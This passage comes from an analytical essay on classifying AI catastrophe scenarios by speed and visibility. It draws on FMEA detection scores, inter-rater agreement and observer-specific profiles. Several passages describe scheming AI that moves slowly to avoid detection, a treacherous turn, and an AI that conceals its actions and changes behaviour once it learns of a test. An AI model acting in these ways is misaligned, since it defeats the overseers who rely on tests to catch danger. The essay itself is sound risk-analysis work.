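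The premise about safeguards is compatible with this overlap, because it requires only that some measures mostly affect speed and others mostly affect visibility. Lifland already judges the two kinds separately. The AI Futures Project supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and its serious disagreements with him are about pace. It wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

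The bigger weakness of a visibility axis is that low visibility has several causes, so people can know a danger is hidden without knowing how to find it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that misaligned AI, human misuse, careless organisations and competition need not share the same safeguards. A planner could use the axis to decide to spend more on detection, but would also need to know why the danger is hidden before choosing a method.

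### Would raters agree?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people agree about the visibility of AI catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki call their work a failure-mode analysis but deliberately assign no scores for detectability. Recoding the scenarios took more guesswork for visibility than for onset length, so raters would probably agree less about visibility.

Engineers have long rated how easily they can detect a problem. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or factory process could fail, then scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely the cause is) and detection. A detection score of 10 means the team is very unlikely to find the problem.

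Shared rating instructions matter even for car parts. According to VDA QMC's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2023), suppliers that sold to both European and North American carmakers had to use two different sets of rating tables, which sometimes caused confusion. The American and German industry associations, AIAG and VDA, eventually agreed on common tables. Their experience suggests that "how visible is it?" is too vague a question for raters. It also suggests that people can improve their criteria over time, though AI researchers can't check their ratings against real catastrophes the way engineers can check theirs against real faults.

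A trial with AI scenarios would have to correct for agreement by chance. Suppose two people label 20 scenarios as visible or hidden, and each calls 14 of them hidden. If they agree on 16 scenarios, their agreement is 80%, which sounds high. But if each had assigned those 14 labels at random, they would still have agreed 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa gives the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

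κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common rule of thumb, 0.52 is moderate. That might be enough to start a discussion about a scenario, but it would be a weak basis for allocating a budget.

Some disagreements would disappear if raters had to specify an observer and a period. For example, two raters might disagree about the flash economy only because one is thinking of executives and the other of the general public. Other disagreements would remain, such as whether a rival company could guess a runaway leader's plan from its computer purchases. The premise about agreement is the weakest of the four because nobody has tested it and the available evidence is mixed.

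### Are the two properties too closely linked?

Even if speed and visibility can vary separately, they may rarely do so. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes research in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Researchers grouped characteristics whose ratings tended to rise and fall together into a few broad factors. One factor, "unknown risk", included both how hard a harm is to observe and how long it takes to appear, which are similar to visibility and speed.

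This grouping may help explain why writers so often treat slow dangers as hidden ones. It is weaker evidence about AI because it describes how people perceived familiar hazards such as chemicals and nuclear power. "Delayed" also referred to the time between exposure and harm, which is closer to the lag after the point of no return than to the length of the onset. The lag and the onset can differ in length, as in a treacherous turn with a ten-year onset and no lag.

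Speed and visibility are probably correlated in AI scenarios, but the reason differs between scenarios. A scheming AI tends to move slowly to avoid detection, whereas erosion of human control may go unnoticed because it happens gradually.

This difference affects what happens when people intervene. Better audits might force a schemer to move even more carefully, so improving visibility would also slow it down. Better statistics wouldn't slow erosion unless people acted on them. Slowing the erosion without improving the statistics might make it harder to notice.

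How much harder a slow change is to notice depends on which readings people compare. Suppose AI's share of decisions starts at 10%, and people notice a change only when two yearly readings differ by more than five percentage points. If the share rises by four points a year, people who compare each reading with the previous year's will never notice, even when it reaches 90% after twenty years. People who compare each reading with the first will notice after two years, when the share is 18%. If the share rises by 20 points a year, both groups will notice after one year, when it is already 30%. People who remember the starting point can therefore catch a slow change at an earlier stage than a fast one.

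Speed or visibility would be redundant only if the two were almost perfectly correlated. Tall people tend to weigh more, but a doctor who recorded only height would miss patients who had lost a lot of weight. Similarly, a planner who assumed every hidden danger was slow would miss the flash economy.

### Would a single warning-time score be enough?

If speed and visibility matter because they determine the warning time, a taxonomy could record the warning time instead. This is appealing because a government mainly needs to know whether it will have enough time to respond.

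But two dangers with the same warning time can need different safeguards. With the alarm level used earlier, the fast, visible danger gives nine months' warning. A danger that moves at a tenth of the speed would also give nine months if observers saw about 21.6% of it. Better tests that increased visibility by a tenth would add only about eight days of warning for the fast danger, but about ten months for the slow one. Someone who knew only the warning times could not tell which danger better tests would help with more.

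Carmakers ran into a similar problem with combined scores. Under the older FMEA method, engineers multiplied severity, occurrence and detection to get a "risk priority number". Suppose a brake fault could kill someone but has an unlikely cause, so it scores 10 for severity and 2 for occurrence. If engineers can easily find the fault, it also scores 2 for detection:

10 × 2 × 2 = 40

If they will probably miss it, the detection score might be 9:

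10 × 2 × 9 = 180

The hard-to-find fault correctly gets the higher number, but the number alone doesn't show why that fault is more dangerous. *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019), a presentation on the associations' new method, uses 80 as an example of a score that different problems can share. A deadly fault that engineers will probably catch can score 10 × 2 × 4 = 80, and a minor fault that they will almost certainly miss can score 2 × 4 × 10 = 80. In total, 21 combinations give 80.

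Multiplying the scores also gives them equal weight and treats them as amounts, although a fault with a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one with a severity of 4. The product looks more precise than the judgements behind it.

In 2019 AIAG and VDA replaced the product with "action priorities". Engineers still assign three scores, but now look up the combination in a table that gives each of the 1,000 possibilities a high, medium or low priority. Severity matters most, then occurrence, then detection. The priority describes how urgently the team should act, rather than how large the risk is. The brake fault gets a low priority if it is easy to detect and a high priority if it is hard to detect. The engineering body SAE International (2021) added action priorities to its standard.

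Quality Digest (2020) praises the new method for being qualitative, because the older occurrence ratings depended on estimates of a failure's probability. That advantage would be even greater for AI catastrophes, for which nobody has reliable probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki face the same problem in defining a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it. They point out that neither has an agreed measure, so subtracting one from the other would first require inventing a common scale. A warning-time score would have the same problem.

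FMEA supports keeping detection separate, and the brake fault shows that detection can change what a team does first. But the new method gives detection the least weight of the three scores, and FMEA has no standard score for speed. FMEA is therefore good evidence against combining everything into one number, but very weak evidence on whether an AI taxonomy needs both speed and visibility.

### Visibility depends on the observer

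Someone could reasonably object that visibility doesn't belong in a classification of scenarios because it describes the observers. The same catastrophe can be obvious to a developer and invisible to a voter, even though it takes the same number of days for both.

In computer security, for example, the visibility of an intrusion can depend on the victim's record-keeping. Kutscher reports that intruders using a program called BRICKSTORM have gone undetected for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly delete their activity logs after 90. An organisation that did this could not trace how such an intruder got in, but one that kept two years of logs might be able to, even if the intruder did the same thing in both cases.

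Classifications of danger can still include facts about the people who face it. FMEA's detection score depends on the tests a manufacturer uses, so the same cracked part could score 2 in one factory and 9 in another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes a 2018 scheme that classifies global catastrophes by which critical systems they affect, how they spread, and how prevention and mitigation fail. The third dimension describes society as much as the disaster.

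The objection does show that a visibility rating means little without a named observer. Visibility ratings also go out of date when observers get better tools or an AI gets better at hiding, so raters should record the date. Speed ratings for a fixed scenario don't need this upkeep, so a visibility axis would take more work to maintain.

### Is deliberate concealment what really matters?

Someone might accept all of this and still prefer to record whether an AI is hiding something. Unlike an unread log, an AI that conceals its actions can change its behaviour in response to a new test. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* already lists intention separately from speed. A taxonomy that used this distinction would separate plots from accidents and drift.

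Concealment isn't a good substitute for visibility, though, because a danger can go unnoticed without it, as the false tip in Philadelphia did.

Concealment can also fail. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes four groups of attackers who used AI agents to break into organisations. CrowdStrike could study the agents at work because all four groups had left their tools in folders that anyone could open. Someone who classified these attacks only by the attackers' wish to stay hidden would have badly misjudged how visible they were.

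Raters should therefore record concealment as a cause of low visibility. When an AI is concealing its actions, a test may stop working once the AI learns about it, so planners need this information to decide how long to trust a reassuring result.

### Four ways to record visibility

A practical objection is that every new axis leaves fewer scenarios in each category. The 2021 classification uses three variables. If each had two values, there would be eight categories, and adding visibility would make 16. With ten scenarios, at least six of the 16 categories would be empty. Chin's seven dimensions allow at least 128 combinations for six risks, and two more dimensions would raise that to at least 512.

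A separate visibility axis creates more categories to fill, which is a problem for anyone who wants to compare the scenarios within each one. It is less serious for someone who wants to describe a single scenario well, because they don't have to fill the other categories. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) reduces 1,000 combinations of ratings to three priority levels. A planner could similarly decide which scenarios need better detection first, without naming every combination of speed, visibility and cause.

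There are at least four ways to include visibility, and the two imaginary cases show how they differ.

| Design | Ten-year plot | One-year handover |
|---|---|---|
| Separate axis | Slow and hidden | Fast and hidden |
| Profile by phase and observer | During the ten years, the developer could find the plot with a good enough test, and the public sees nothing. On the last day, everyone sees the seizure. | Each ministry sees its own decisions, a regulator could add them up, and the public mostly sees lower prices. |
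| Single warning-time score | Up to ten years if a test works, and otherwise none | Less than a year, and possibly none |
| Note on an existing label | "Sudden", after a long hidden preparation | "Gradual", but could finish within a year without the public noticing |

A separate axis is easy to use and makes people consider visibility for every scenario. It would have prevented most of the mistakes in the recoded taxonomies. But the label "hidden" describes the plot's final day poorly and doesn't show that a regulator could detect the handover by collecting the right figures.

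A profile avoids both problems but takes much more work. With three observers and two phases, raters would have to make six judgements for each scenario, or 60 for all ten. People would also struggle to compare 60 entries at a glance. If raters can't agree on "visible" or "hidden", some may not agree on a profile either.

Other fields are moving towards profiles. The 2019 FMEA handbook added a supplementary analysis for systems that combine mechanics and electronics, with separate ratings for how often a fault occurs and how well the system monitors for it. Gray explains that this analysis has its own table of action priorities, so engineers don't have to use one detection score for every purpose.

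Computer security is changing for a different reason. In February 2026, CrowdStrike called breakout time, the time an intruder takes to spread from the first machine, "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed". Columbus reports that by November the company was moving away from this measure because AI agents had made it less useful. In one break-in at an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked it, and collected five sets of scrambled login details within another 17 minutes. Nicole (2026) reports in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* that such attackers can complete a whole intrusion in minutes, so the time to a single milestone is less informative about the attack.

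Columbus describes six possible replacements for breakout time, including timing each stage of an attack separately and measuring how long it takes to cut off an AI agent's access. Security experts haven't agreed on which to use. AI researchers might have the same problem if each group chose its own phases and observers for its profiles.

A single warning-time score is the most useful design for an official deciding whether to act today, provided the official can also see the speed and visibility behind it. For imaginary scenarios, the score would mostly obscure the guesses used to produce it. The table lists the warning time for the same plot as "up to ten years" and "otherwise none", depending on one uncertain fact about a test.

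Adding a note about visibility to each scenario takes the least work. For a scheme that sorts scenarios by cause, such as Kasirzadeh's, a sentence about who could notice what would be enough. But writers can easily leave notes out, and notes are hard to search or compare when everyone words them differently.

Visibility should be classified separately, and a short profile is the best format for it. The profile could cover the developer, regulators and the public, before and after the point of no return. For each observer in each period, a rater would record whether they could detect the danger, whether they would recognise it, and the main cause of any failure to do either. People who use an established taxonomy for another purpose can keep its labels and add a note on visibility.

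The choice between a profile and a note should depend on a trial. Several people could read the seven takeover stories separately, fill in the profile for each, and check how often they agreed beyond chance. If, for example, they agreed about the developer but not the public, they could keep the developer entries and rewrite the instructions for the public ones. If they still couldn't agree after a few attempts, it would be more honest to explain the uncertainty in a written note than to give a score.
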